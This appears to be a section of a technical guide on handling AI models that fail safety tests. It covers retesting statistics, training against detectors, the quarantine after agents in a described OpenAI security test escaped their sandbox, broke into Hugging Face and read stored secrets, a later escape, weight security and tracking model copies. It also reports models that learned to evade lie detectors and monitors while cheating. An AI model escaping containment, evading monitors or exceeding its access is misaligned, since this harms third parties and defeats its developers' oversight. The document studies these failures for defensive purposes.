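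Retesting an unchanged version creates a different problem. Many tests involve chance, since a model's answers vary from run to run. If an unsafe version has a 20% chance of passing each time and the results are independent, the chance that it passes at least once in five attempts is

1 − 0.8^5 = 67%

A developer that accepted any version that passed at least once in five tests would accept 67 of the 100 unsafe candidates and nearly all the safe ones. About 7% of the accepted versions would be unsafe, three times the share with a single test.

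Repeated testing can also help, if the developer counts every result. If each version were tested five times, only about 1 unsafe version in 3,000 would pass every time, though 23% of the safe versions would fail at least once. In practice, repeating a test is less informative, because a test that doesn't include a situation that triggers the fault will miss it every time.

The calculation also assumes that the developer knows its test's catch rate, but developers often don't. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different for a test that catches 60% of failures than for one that catches 99%. If neither test raises false alarms, the real failure rate is 5% in the first case and about 3% in the second. Developers can estimate the catch rate by running the test on models that researchers have deliberately made unsafe, although these may be easier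 to catch than models that became unsafe by accident.

### Filtering with a test or training against it

A developer can use a test as a filter, discarding any trained candidate that fails, or train against the test, penalising the model during training whenever it fails. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, argues that filtering is a good idea and that training against the test is doomed.

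The post describes a hypothetical developer whose training ideas are mostly bad, so 90% of its models are misaligned. Its test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The test is also easy to get around, because a tiny change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would produce a misaligned model that passes.

Under these assumptions, if the developer filters, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass out of every 100, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer trains against the test, the chance would be only about 10%, according to the post, the same as without a test, because training will probably make the tiny change and leave the misalignment in place. The 10% is a guess about how training behaves and doesn't follow from the assumptions.

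The post also compares the two methods to two ways of finding a French speaker to give a million pounds to. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first who can do it probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so the next person who walks past looks up the translation, whether or not they speak French.

#### When training against the test might pay

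*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a direct reply, objects that training against a test may also produce more aligned models. A penalty early in training, while the model is still too weak to fake good behaviour, might have a lasting effect. The developer should then compare how much worse the test becomes with how much safer the models become. In the example with 10% unsafe candidates, a drop in the catch rate from 80% to 20% would be worth accepting only if training also cut the unsafe share to below 2.7%.

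In some cases, cost is another reason to train a failed model further instead of discarding it. With the figures in the original post, only 18 of every 100 models pass, so a developer that discarded every failure would need five or six training runs on average to get one that passes. This is manageable if each run repeats only a short final stage, but no company is likely to discard five complete frontier models.

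In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to help label training examples, and rewarded lies that it missed more than the truth. Some models became honest, while others deceived users more than 85% of the time and evaded the detector. Models were more likely to become honest when the detector caught more lies, when training kept them closer to the original model, and when they learned from fixed examples instead of their own attempts. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) found that models trained against the same monitor could end with equally low suspicion scores but very different amounts of cheating, so a developer needs to check behaviour separately.

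These results contradict the claim that training against a detector always fails. They also show why a developer should not use the same detector to decide whether the training worked.

#### When filtering fails

Filtering works as expected only if the candidates are independent, and several attempts by the same team rarely are. They share data, code and ideas, so one failure is evidence that the next candidate has a problem too. Suppose a training recipe has a 90% chance of being sound and a 10% chance of being flawed. If it is sound, 10% of its candidates are unsafe, and if it is flawed, 90% are. The developer keeps producing candidates from this recipe until one passes the same test as before.

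| Failures before the first pass | Chance that the passing candidate is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 57% |

After three failures, the recipe is probably flawed, and the candidate that finally passes more likely than not has a flaw that the test missed. The developer can avoid this problem by discarding the recipe as well as the candidates. The reply to the original post similarly recommends using good tests on throwaway runs to learn which training ideas are bad.

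A repaired version is even less like an independent sample, since it is usually built from the one that failed. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, consider what might happen over a long series of such repairs. Developers correct each fault they see, but faults that the tests miss stay in the model, and every change might add another. If each repair had a 2% chance of adding a fault the tests could not detect, the chance of at least one after ten repairs would be about 18%.

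It is unclear how quickly such faults would accumulate. In a simulation with 10,000 AI agents, Clymer and colleagues found that alignment declined slowly, because selection also removed the agents most prone to change. With a different starting population, it declined much faster. A small experiment with real language models was inconclusive. The researchers think the hypothesis is probably false for current models, or at least that it will not be a problem in practice.

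The case for filtering is therefore strongest when a developer starts again from a point before the fault and changes the training recipe. It is weaker when the developer repeatedly patches one version, because keeping only the patches that raise a test score gradually fits the model to the test, even without a penalty in training.

### Rules for a second test

#### Held-out tests

A held-out test is one that the developer keeps out of training and does not use to choose between repairs. It should also cover a different kind of problem from those used in the repair. If a company repairs its coding agent with tasks about passwords, a new password task shows only whether the agent learned to handle passwords properly. A better test would involve a different restriction, such as a spending limit or an instruction not to delete anything.

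Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) develop a mathematical theory of this idea in *Alignment via Generalization*. They define each requirement by a kind of situation, a way of scoring the model, and a limit on how bad the score may be. A developer trains the model on some requirements, then measures how much worse it does on new requirements drawn from the same population. The developer must stop changing the model before this evaluation starts.

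With scores between 0 and 1, their simplest method estimates the gap to within *ε*, with a probability of error of at most *δ*, if the number of fresh requirements is

*N* = 8 ln(4/*δ*) / *ε*²

For an estimate within 0.1 at 95% confidence, this comes to 3,506 fresh requirements and about 70,000 examples in total. Few developers could write that many distinct safety requirements for one retest. A smaller set supports a weaker claim. By the rule of three described earlier, a model that meets all of 30 randomly chosen requirements probably fails fewer than about 10% of similar ones. Neither calculation covers requirements that nobody thought to include, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave the choice of requirements as an open problem.

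A second test with different weaknesses also helps. If two independent tests each catch 80% of unsafe candidates and pass 95% of safe ones, only 0.5% of the candidates that pass both are unsafe, compared with 2.3% of those that pass a single test. The tests are unlikely to be fully independent, especially if the model can recognise both as tests.

Developers can accidentally make a held-out test unreliable. Opus 4's pretraining data included about 150,000 published transcripts from an earlier Anthropic experiment, and some early snapshots repeated fictional details from them. Anthropic largely removed this behaviour with further training, but it could no longer rely on tests related to that experiment. A test also stops being held out once staff use its results to plan the next repair. A developer that expects several repairs needs several held-out tests, or an outside tester who reports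 only whether the model passed.

#### A limit on attempts and a record of failures

A developer could decide before the first retest how many attempts it will allow. It might allow one retest of an unchanged version, but only if staff can identify a fault in the original test, such as a broken tool. After two or three failed repairs, it would have to stop and review the training recipe. Any exact limit is somewhat arbitrary, and a strict one could lead the developer to discard a good model after an unlucky result. But without a limit, staff under pressure to release can keep trying until a version passes.

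The people who approve the release also need a record of every failure, including discarded candidates and abandoned repairs. A report that contains only the final score doesn't show whether a version passed the first time or after four failures. Anthropic came close to this practice when it tested Opus 4 for dangerous abilities. It tested many snapshots and gave its decision-makers all the scores, so they could see a high score from an earlier snapshot even if the final version scored low. The same practice would be useful for bad tendencies, although failures from before a repair should count for less than failures in the final version.

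#### An explanation of the cause

Finally, a rule could require the developer to explain why the version failed before releasing the repaired one. An explanation helps staff decide how far back to go and which other versions to check. For example, if a missing dataset caused the fault, every version trained without that dataset is suspect.

The developer should use its explanation of the failure to make a prediction that could turn out wrong, because a plausible story is easy to write after the fact. For example, Anthropic could have trained a copy of Opus 4 with the missing dataset restored and no other change, then compared it with the early snapshot. The difference would have shown how much of the problem came from the omission. Such an experiment is expensive with a large model, and some faults have several causes that researchers cannot separate. In those cases, the developer could treat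 the cause as unknown and release the repaired version first to a small group under close monitoring, as OpenAI did inside the company with its long-running model.

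## Isolating a failed version inside the company

A developer can quarantine a failed version if it decides not to repair it, or needs to keep it while staff work out what went wrong. Quarantine means keeping the weights where nobody can run, copy or build on them without special approval. The best-documented quarantine took place at OpenAI in July 2026, after agents in one of its security tests escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

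Most of this activity came from an internal research model. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few staff used it, and OpenAI never intended to release it.

### The July 2026 quarantine

The dates come from the technical report on the incident that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
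| 19 July | Began stopping the security test after an alert |
| 20 July | Blocked the test from running at all and cut the research environment's network access |
| By 23 July | Received reports that all jobs using the model's family had stopped, and locked the weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | Found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family |
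| No date given | Moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys |

#### Stopping jobs and blocking new ones

A running job keeps its own copy of the weights in memory, so moving or deleting the stored file does not stop it. Staff therefore have to stop the jobs first, which ends any harm in progress and prevents training jobs from saving new checkpoints that staff would also have to find. OpenAI's responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July, and in that time agents were still getting into more of the company's internal systems.

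Stopping a job may not be enough, because scheduling software may restart a job that ended unexpectedly, and a colleague who hasn't heard about the problem may launch another. On 20 July, OpenAI made the security test fail whenever anyone tried to start it. This did not block the model itself, so staff could presumably have used it for other work until the wider shutdown a few days later. Blocking access to the weights is safer because it applies to every kind of job.

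OpenAI seems to have had no single control for isolating a failed version. In August it was still developing tools to let responders halt evaluations across the company by type of job, agent or task.

It is also unclear what was left for the second order to stop on 25 July if every job had stopped by 23 July. The order may have only extended the shutdown to derivatives. But the earlier reports were certainly incomplete, because they did not include the checkpoint that OpenAI found on 29 July.

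#### Finding and moving the copies

On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. The announcement may have been accurate about that model, but a related checkpoint had been missed and was still available at the time. It was found the next day.

OpenAI describes the missed checkpoint as "low-traffic", which probably explains why nobody noticed it. Responders who look for busy jobs will find the most heavily used versions. A saved file that nobody is running produces no traffic, so they also have to search storage, including backups, staff members' working folders and any copies that outside testers hold. Finding derivatives takes other methods.

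Once responders have found the copies, they can move the weights to storage that very few people can open. This prevents accidents as well as theft. Research programs often load a model from a fixed location, and if the file is no longer there, they fail instead of running the unsafe version.

Moving a failed version isolates it only if staff also remove the originals; otherwise, they have only added a copy. Before removing the originals, they should check that the file hashes of the copies match, because a transfer error could leave investigators with a damaged file and no original. OpenAI removed the "available" copies from their original research locations. The word "available" leaves open whether other copies remained, for example in old backups.

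#### Changing the encryption keys

Before a quarantine, many people and programs may have had the key that decrypts a research model's weights, and some may have kept it. Rekeying means encrypting the weights again with a new key that fewer people hold, so that the old key can't open the file in restricted storage.

Rekeying does not protect a copy that someone already took along with the old key. It also leaves forgotten copies readable unless the developer destroys every copy of the old key. Destroying a key can be easier than finding every copy of the weights, because developers can keep keys in special hardware that never releases them.

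In July, agents read hundreds of stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, so the company had good reason to replace its keys. OpenAI has not said whether the keys to the weights were among those secrets, and it does not appear to have announced that it has finished replacing its keys.

#### Approving exceptions

Investigators may need to run a quarantined model, so someone must be able to approve exceptions. If staff don't know who that is, they may arrange access informally, and after a few months the quarantine may no longer be enforced. OpenAI decides separately for each job whether a model can run again, and sets conditions on its environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. Its published account does not name the person who approves these runs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting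 it.

The weeks before the breach show why such rules are needed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity linked to the same security test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline and made repairs. It resumed its security tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. A different team had seen related behaviour in late May, but the leaders handling the July alert did not understand its significance. A rule about who can approve a restart should therefore also specify what that person must find out first.

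A written record of each exception helps investigators if something goes wrong. It could include the hash of the exact file, the names of the people who requested and approved access, the purpose, the location and the date access ends. It should also cover the model's outputs, because training another model on them creates a derivative outside the quarantine.

#### What the quarantine covered

Almost everything known about the quarantine comes from OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Their work did not cover OpenAI's remediation, and they did not see the company's report before it came out. Their findings therefore neither support nor contradict OpenAI's account of what happened to the weights.

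OpenAI did not quarantine GPT-5.6 Sol, which stayed on sale even though agents running on it also took part in the breach. One defence is that the test ran without the safeguards in customers' versions. When OpenAI later added ChatGPT's usual system prompt and software, the tendency to attack infrastructure in the test fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. But staff will want to test Sol and later models without those safeguards again, so the research environment also had to become safer.

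On 19 July, agents running on a third model, an internal one from the same family as Astra, gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI does not make clear whether it locked that model's weights too. Quarantining Astra's whole family would have stopped work on the company's next flagship, so the choice of which models to quarantine had large commercial consequences.

### OpenAI's wider controls in August

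Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as a pause in "some aspects" of training, and OpenAI's announcement does not mention pretraining. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, while the company used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its new safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

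Astra had no part in the breach, but from 7 August OpenAI treated it as possibly Critical. The company required its strictest security for all work with Astra and for all other cybersecurity work. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold until staff could move them to the new environments. Safety and alignment research moved first, which makes sense because its results help OpenAI decide whether other work can safely resume. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures.

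Under the August rule described earlier, staff have 30 minutes to rule out a real problem, but that time starts only when an alert reaches them. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes after its monitors find something serious, so a dangerous run could continue for an hour even if everyone follows the rules. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if staff don't respond quickly.

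OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds 20% overhead, although the share varies a good deal. At that rate, a job that runs a model on 1,000 chips would need about 200 more for the monitors. This is a substantial burden for a company short of chips, and staff under pressure may be tempted to exempt jobs that seem harmless. The security test that led to the breach had no such monitoring.

OpenAI calculates that the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents got into Hugging Face. That was an easy test, because OpenAI had used the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. A harder test came within a month.

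### The second halt in September

On 20 September, a research model in training got limited internet access through a gap in the network controls. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since announcing its August measures, and considers those measures insufficient. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

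According to a company statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, OpenAI's safety argument for this run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, but monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, a large improvement on July, when agents had been online for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to them. Staff then took too long to respond. If the alert was of the most serious kind, the August rule gave them 30 minutes to rule out a real problem or pause the run, and they took about five times as long.

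OpenAI then halted all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at the company, wrote that "all inference" for those models had stopped. The company's formal statement was slightly narrower and covered only inference with tools, which it defined broadly. The halt applied to internal work, so customers could still use Astra.

OpenAI decided not to continue training the model that had escaped. It planned a new run with more alignment work, so it discarded this version instead of trying to repair it. The company does not appear to have said what happened to the weights. Israel National News reported that a company spokesperson did not expect this to be the last pause.

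During the 11-day halt, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the rebuilt research environments. According to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents used previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new training environments as offline.

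The agents found real routes out that the company's engineers had missed, which is a reason to trust the test. But it also suggests that the environments contained many flaws, and nobody can tell how many are left. METR and Redwood Research had found more weaknesses in a separate pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

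### Protecting the weights from theft

A thief who copies a failed version can run it elsewhere, without the developer's monitoring or network limits. In 2024, RAND published a scale of five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
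| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

The right level depends on why the version failed. Few people would try to steal a chat assistant that failed only because it flatters users, since it offers little they can't get elsewhere. A model that can break into well-protected networks would interest foreign intelligence services, so it may need level 4 or 5.

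RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. Quarantining a failed version does both. A quarantined version is also easier to protect than one serving customers, which has to be decrypted in the memory of many machines. If nobody is running the failed version, it can stay encrypted on a drive with no network connection.

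The attacking agents in the July incident are hard to place on this scale. They started inside OpenAI's research environment with working credentials, so they resembled insiders more than outside hackers. There is no sign that they tried to steal weights, but a developer that lets a failed version run near its own weights should plan for an insider that can find new software flaws and work without tiring.

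#### Two-person approval

Under two-person approval, nobody can copy or open the weights alone. This prevents theft by a single dishonest employee or by an attacker who controls one employee's account. Anthropic introduced two-person approval in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 protections.

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over each authorised person's account, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that the attacker controls enough accounts to open the weights.

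| People with access | One approval needed | Two approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% |

With 100 people on the list, a second approval helps less than one might expect, because an attacker can use any two of them. Cutting the list to five helps more, and doing both works best. An attacker who controls the login system may get every account at once, so the two approvals should go through separate systems. The second approver also has to check each request properly, which is less likely if dozens arrive every day.

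#### Limits on outgoing data

Large models are slow to steal over a slow connection. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits a second, copying it takes

8,000,000,000,000 / 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. At 10 megabits a second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days. A developer that limits outgoing data to the slower speed therefore gives its security staff much longer to notice a theft. Anthropic also introduced limits of this kind in May 2025.

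The difference in connection speed matters when a response is slow. In the two and a half hours before OpenAI manually stopped the September run, a thief with a 10-gigabit connection could have taken 11 copies of a one-terabyte model. At 10 megabits, the thief would have had about 1% of one copy, which is probably useless.

A thief could cut the nine days to a little over two by compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality. Using ten connections, each at the permitted speed, would cut the nine days to about 22 hours, so the limit has to apply to the total leaving the building. Even then, someone could send a small amount each day for months. A developer can detect this by adding up the outgoing data over long periods, but only if ordinary traffic is small enough for the theft to stand out.

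A busy chat service needs to send a lot of data to its customers, which restricts how tightly the developer can limit outgoing data. A quarantined version has no customers, so the developer can block almost all data from leaving its storage. These limits don't stop an employee from carrying out a hard drive, which takes physical security to prevent, such as searches at the door and machines that don't accept external drives.

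### Versions without safeguards

Developers deliberately make and keep some versions that would fail almost any test of refusals. These are the "helpful-only" versions introduced earlier, which OpenAI calls "rail-free". A developer can make one by leaving out the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, or by removing the refusals afterwards with more training. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots from different points in training, as well as the release candidate.

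These versions show testers the full extent of a model's abilities, and they are also useful for testing filters. For example, staff may want to know whether a filter would block instructions for making a toxin. If the model refuses to write them, staff learn little about the filter because it has nothing to block.

Removing refusals may also change more than the developer intended. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just*, a LessWrong post, cites research in which models without guardrails wrote in their reasoning that they were ignoring human values. OpenAI had reduced cybersecurity refusals in the models it tested in July but, as the post notes, has not disclosed how it did so or what other alignment training the models had received. It is therefore unclear whether this change contributed to the breach.

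A helpful-only version of a very capable model is at least as dangerous to lose as most failed versions, because a thief would not need to get around any refusals. Developers should give it the same storage, approvals and network limits as a quarantined model. They can often delete it between tests too, since removing refusals again usually takes far less computing than training the model. The main drawback is that the new copy may not behave exactly like the old one, which makes results harder to compare.

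### Deleting or keeping a failed version

OpenAI isolated the July model but does not appear to have deleted it. Deletion would end the risk of theft from OpenAI if the company found every copy. If all the copies are encrypted, it can destroy the key instead of the files. Outsiders could not easily verify either method. Even after deleting a model, a developer that still has the training data, the recipe and an earlier checkpoint could train a similar one.

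The strongest reason to keep the weights is that researchers can answer some questions only by running the model. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted. These records can't show what the same model would have done in a different test. The July test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, 93% were among those 198, which suggests that impossible tasks drove much of the behaviour. To test this, researchers could run the same model on solvable tasks alone and count how often it still broke the rules.

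A failed version is also useful for checking new safety tests, since it is a more realistic example than a model that researchers deliberately made unsafe. The company may also have legal reasons to keep it. The breach led to a US Senate investigation, and if OpenAI deleted the main model during it, the company could be accused of destroying evidence.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. Its reasons included research on past models and the possibility that models have interests of their own. The promise does not cover a snapshot that fails before staff have used it much. But if a released model later proves dangerous, Anthropic would have to either quarantine it indefinitely or break the promise by deleting it.

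The case for deletion gets stronger the longer a failed version is kept and the more sites store it. If each site has a 1% chance of a successful theft each year, the chance that the weights are stolen within ten years is about 10% with one site and 26% with three. Keeping 20 failed checkpoints at a single site adds little to the chance of a break-in, but it lets the thief choose the most dangerous one. The company may also be tempted to use a stored version, for example if a competitor pulls ahead and the failed model is very good at research.

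The harm from a theft probably declines as other models catch up. OpenAI expected many outside models, including open ones, to soon have abilities comparable to the July model's. Deleting the weights therefore prevents the most harm in the first few months, when they are also most useful to investigators.

For most failed versions, a reasonable compromise is to keep one representative checkpoint, with its test results and training records, and delete the near-duplicates. The developer should set a date on which someone has to justify keeping the checkpoint longer. Immediate deletion makes more sense when staff already understand the fault, or when the model is so dangerous that the company's security could not stop the people likely to want it. For example, a company that can only keep out ordinary criminals would do better to immediately delete a model that could help design a new biological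 weapon, even if researchers still had questions about it.

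## Tracking copies and models derived from a failed version

Staff can complete a quarantine only if they know where the failed version's copies are and which other models it was used to make. Even while searching for one model family in July 2026, OpenAI took several days to notice a remaining checkpoint. Searching is much easier if the developer has recorded each version's origins and location from the start.

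### What a registry entry contains

A model registry is a database in which a developer records its versions. Suppose a company has a coding agent called Coder that failed a test because it used other people's passwords. Its entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for Coder |
|---|---|
| Identifier | coder-2.1 |
| File hash | A code computed from the exact weights |
| Parents | base-2, by further training |
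| Training data | code-tasks-7, plus the names of any models that wrote or scored the data |
| Test results | Failed the permissions test on 3 March; passed the biology tests |
| Storage locations | Main research storage, one backup, one outside tester |
| Permitted uses | None without special approval |

Test results should be recorded under a file's hash rather than its name, because staff often reuse names such as "coder-latest" for new files. The list of a model's parent models should include how the model was derived from each one, because a compressed copy is more likely to share a parent's fault than a model that has had months of further training.

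Training software should create the entry automatically whenever it saves a checkpoint. The K2 project published 380 checkpoints, and few researchers would record that many by hand.

The entries also need protection, since someone could change "failed" to "passed". *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, proposes tamper-proof records of a model's metadata, including information like this. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* takes a system designed to detect altered photos and videos and applies it to models and datasets. It also covers fine-tuning and new versions.

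### Hashes, signatures and approved lists

A large model usually consists of many files. Signing software can hash each file and list the hashes in a single document called a manifest. Hashing the largest K2 model, which is 758 gigabytes, would take about 13 minutes at one gigabyte a second, or less if several machines share the work.

A hash shows whether a file has changed since the hash was recorded, but an intruder who can replace both the weights and the recorded hash can make the new file pass the check. To prevent this, the release team digitally signs the manifest containing the hash with a private key that only the team holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, which no longer matches if the intruder alters the manifest.

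The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a standard format for signing models, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). It works with model files of any type or size, and developers can choose between several systems for managing keys, including Sigstore, which ties a signature to an identity such as a company login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives one command for signing a model and another for checking it against the supposed signer's identity. A talk at SciPy (2025), a scientific computing conference, extended the method to cover datasets and related files in the same manifest. OpenSSF's podcast episode *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) also discusses signatures for AI agent workflows.

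A valid signature does not mean that a model is safe. If the release team signed Coder before the test, the signature stays valid after Coder fails. The program that loads models therefore needs a separate list of approved versions. It could work as follows:

1. Compute the hashes of the files and compare them with the manifest.
2. Check that the right team signed the manifest.
3. Look for the version on the list approved for this particular use, such as internal testing or customer service.
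4. Load the model if all three checks succeed. Otherwise, refuse and alert the security team.

Google (2023) proposed building signature checks into the standard functions for saving and loading models, so researchers would not have to remember an extra step. The serving system should also repeat the third check regularly, to catch any model that was already running when staff removed it from the list.

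A list of approved versions excludes altered copies of a failed model by default. A list of forbidden versions would be much weaker, because altered copies have new hashes that aren't on it. Changing one of Coder's billions of weights by a tiny amount gives the model a completely different hash without changing how it behaves. Compressing the weights or saving them in another file format also produces a new hash.

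Researchers create new checkpoints all day, and they may look for ways around the system if each one needs a person's approval. The registry could instead give each new checkpoint the strictest limits that apply to any of its parents. A checkpoint made from ordinary models would be available for research immediately, but one made from Coder would not. This works only if the registry records each checkpoint's parents correctly and the machine uses the approved loader. Someone who copies the weights to their own computer can load them with other software.

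### Following the links from a failed version

A developer can treat its registry as a graph, in which each model or dataset is a point and each link leads from a parent to something made from it. Once a version fails, a simple program can find everything downstream:

1. Mark the failed version and put it on a list of items to examine.
2. Take an item off the list and find everything made directly from it.
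3. Put a hold on each of these, unless it already has one, and add it to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.
5. Test each held model, and lift its hold only if it passes.

Suppose the company that made Coder has eight models:

| Model | How the company made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Pretraining | Not held |
| Coder | Further training of Base | Failed |
| Coder Lite | Compressed copy of Coder | Held |
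| Chat | Further training of Base | Not held |
| Chat Lite | Compressed copy of Chat | Not held |
| Blend | Merge of Coder and Chat | Held |
| Helpdesk | Further training of Blend | Held |
| Pupil | Training of Base on answers that Coder wrote | Held |

The program starts with Coder and finds Coder Lite, Blend and the dataset of Coder's answers. It finds nothing derived from Coder Lite, but finds that Helpdesk was derived from Blend and Pupil from the dataset. The program then stops, with four models and one dataset on hold. Holding the dataset also prevents anyone from training another model on it later.

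Staff should start by testing the held model that could do the most damage, probably Helpdesk if customers are using it. They should not clear Helpdesk just because Blend passes. Merging Coder with Chat may have weakened the password habit enough for Blend to pass, and further training could have strengthened it again in Helpdesk.

The program follows links only towards descendants, so staff also need to find out where the fault began. If Base has the same behaviour, they should run the program again from Base, which would put Chat and Chat Lite on hold too. If a faulty dataset was the cause, they should run it from the dataset. Anthropic had left a dataset out when training the early Claude Opus 4 snapshot, and a registry search could have listed every other version trained without it.

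A fault in an early checkpoint can put nearly all of a company's models on hold, which would be hard to sustain for long. If the developer understands the fault, it can narrow the search for affected models. For example, if Coder failed only because a filter outside the weights had stopped working, its descendants have not inherited the fault, and staff should look for other models that use the same filter.

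The trace also misses any link that nobody recorded. A researcher might copy Coder to a private folder, train it for a day, and save the result as "experiment-14". The new model's hash would match nothing in the registry, so staff would have to recognise it another way.

### Recognising related weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents statistical tests for whether two models come from the same starting weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small units, and their order is arbitrary because swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's output. If two models started from different random weights, similar units would therefore be in the same positions only by chance. But further training usually changes each unit only gradually, so unit 500 in a derived model still resembles unit 500 in its parent.

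The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the two orders agree. It then calculates a p-value, the chance of at least this much agreement if the models were unrelated. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train its parent.

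Someone who wants to hide a copy can defeat this test by shuffling the units. A second test matches the units by their activity before measuring how similar they are. Unlike the first test, it doesn't give an exact p-value, but it reliably separated related from unrelated models, even when the researchers had retrained entire layers from scratch. It could also identify which layers Meta had used from an 8-billion-weight Llama model to make a smaller one.

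A developer that searches a large archive needs a strict p-value threshold. If it compares Coder with 10,000 unrelated files and treats any p-value below 0.05 as a match, it should expect about 500 false alarms. At a threshold of one in a million, it should expect almost none. The strict threshold can still catch most real copies, because the p-values for related models in the study were extremely small.

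The bigger difficulty inside a company is that most of its models are related. Seven of the eight models in the example come from Base, so the test would match Coder with Chat as well as with Coder Lite. To check whether experiment-14 came from Coder, staff could subtract Base's weights from both and see whether the remaining changes are similar. *modelDNA* (2026) proposes a method for this kind of problem that samples the weights to check a model's ancestry and identify the models used in a merge.

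#### Fingerprints

A model fingerprint is a set of measurements that should stay similar when someone modifies the model. *SELF* (2025) computes one from the weights. It recognised six models that developers had made by training Llama 2-7B further, including some that an older method missed. It also recognised a model made by merging.

Pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller, makes fingerprints taken directly from the weights less reliable. *AttnDiff* (2026) instead uses the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word affects the next one. Pruned copies scored at least 0.9879 for similarity to the original, where 1 means identical, while some weight-based fingerprints failed completely. Before relying on such scores, a developer should compare its own separate models with each other, because a score of 0.99 is weak evidence of copying if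 two separate models score 0.98.

Other fingerprints rely on behaviour and don't require access to the weights. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses prompts designed to make a model favour certain words, then checks whether a suspect model favours the same words. Across two open models, the method identified between 87.5% and 97.8% of copies that had been further trained or compressed, and wrongly matched at most 0.6% of unrelated models. It also identified 64 of 70 merged models (91%).

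Even these low error rates can produce many mistakes in a large search. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 stored models come from Coder, and the fingerprint recognises 90% of them with a false alarm rate of 0.6%. It would find 90 of these models and miss 10. It would also flag about 59 of the other 9,900, so roughly 40% of the flagged models would not come from Coder. Staff could rule these out by comparing weights, but the 10 missed models would remain in storage. The false alarm rate could also be higher in practice, because many of the company's other models would be Coder's siblings.

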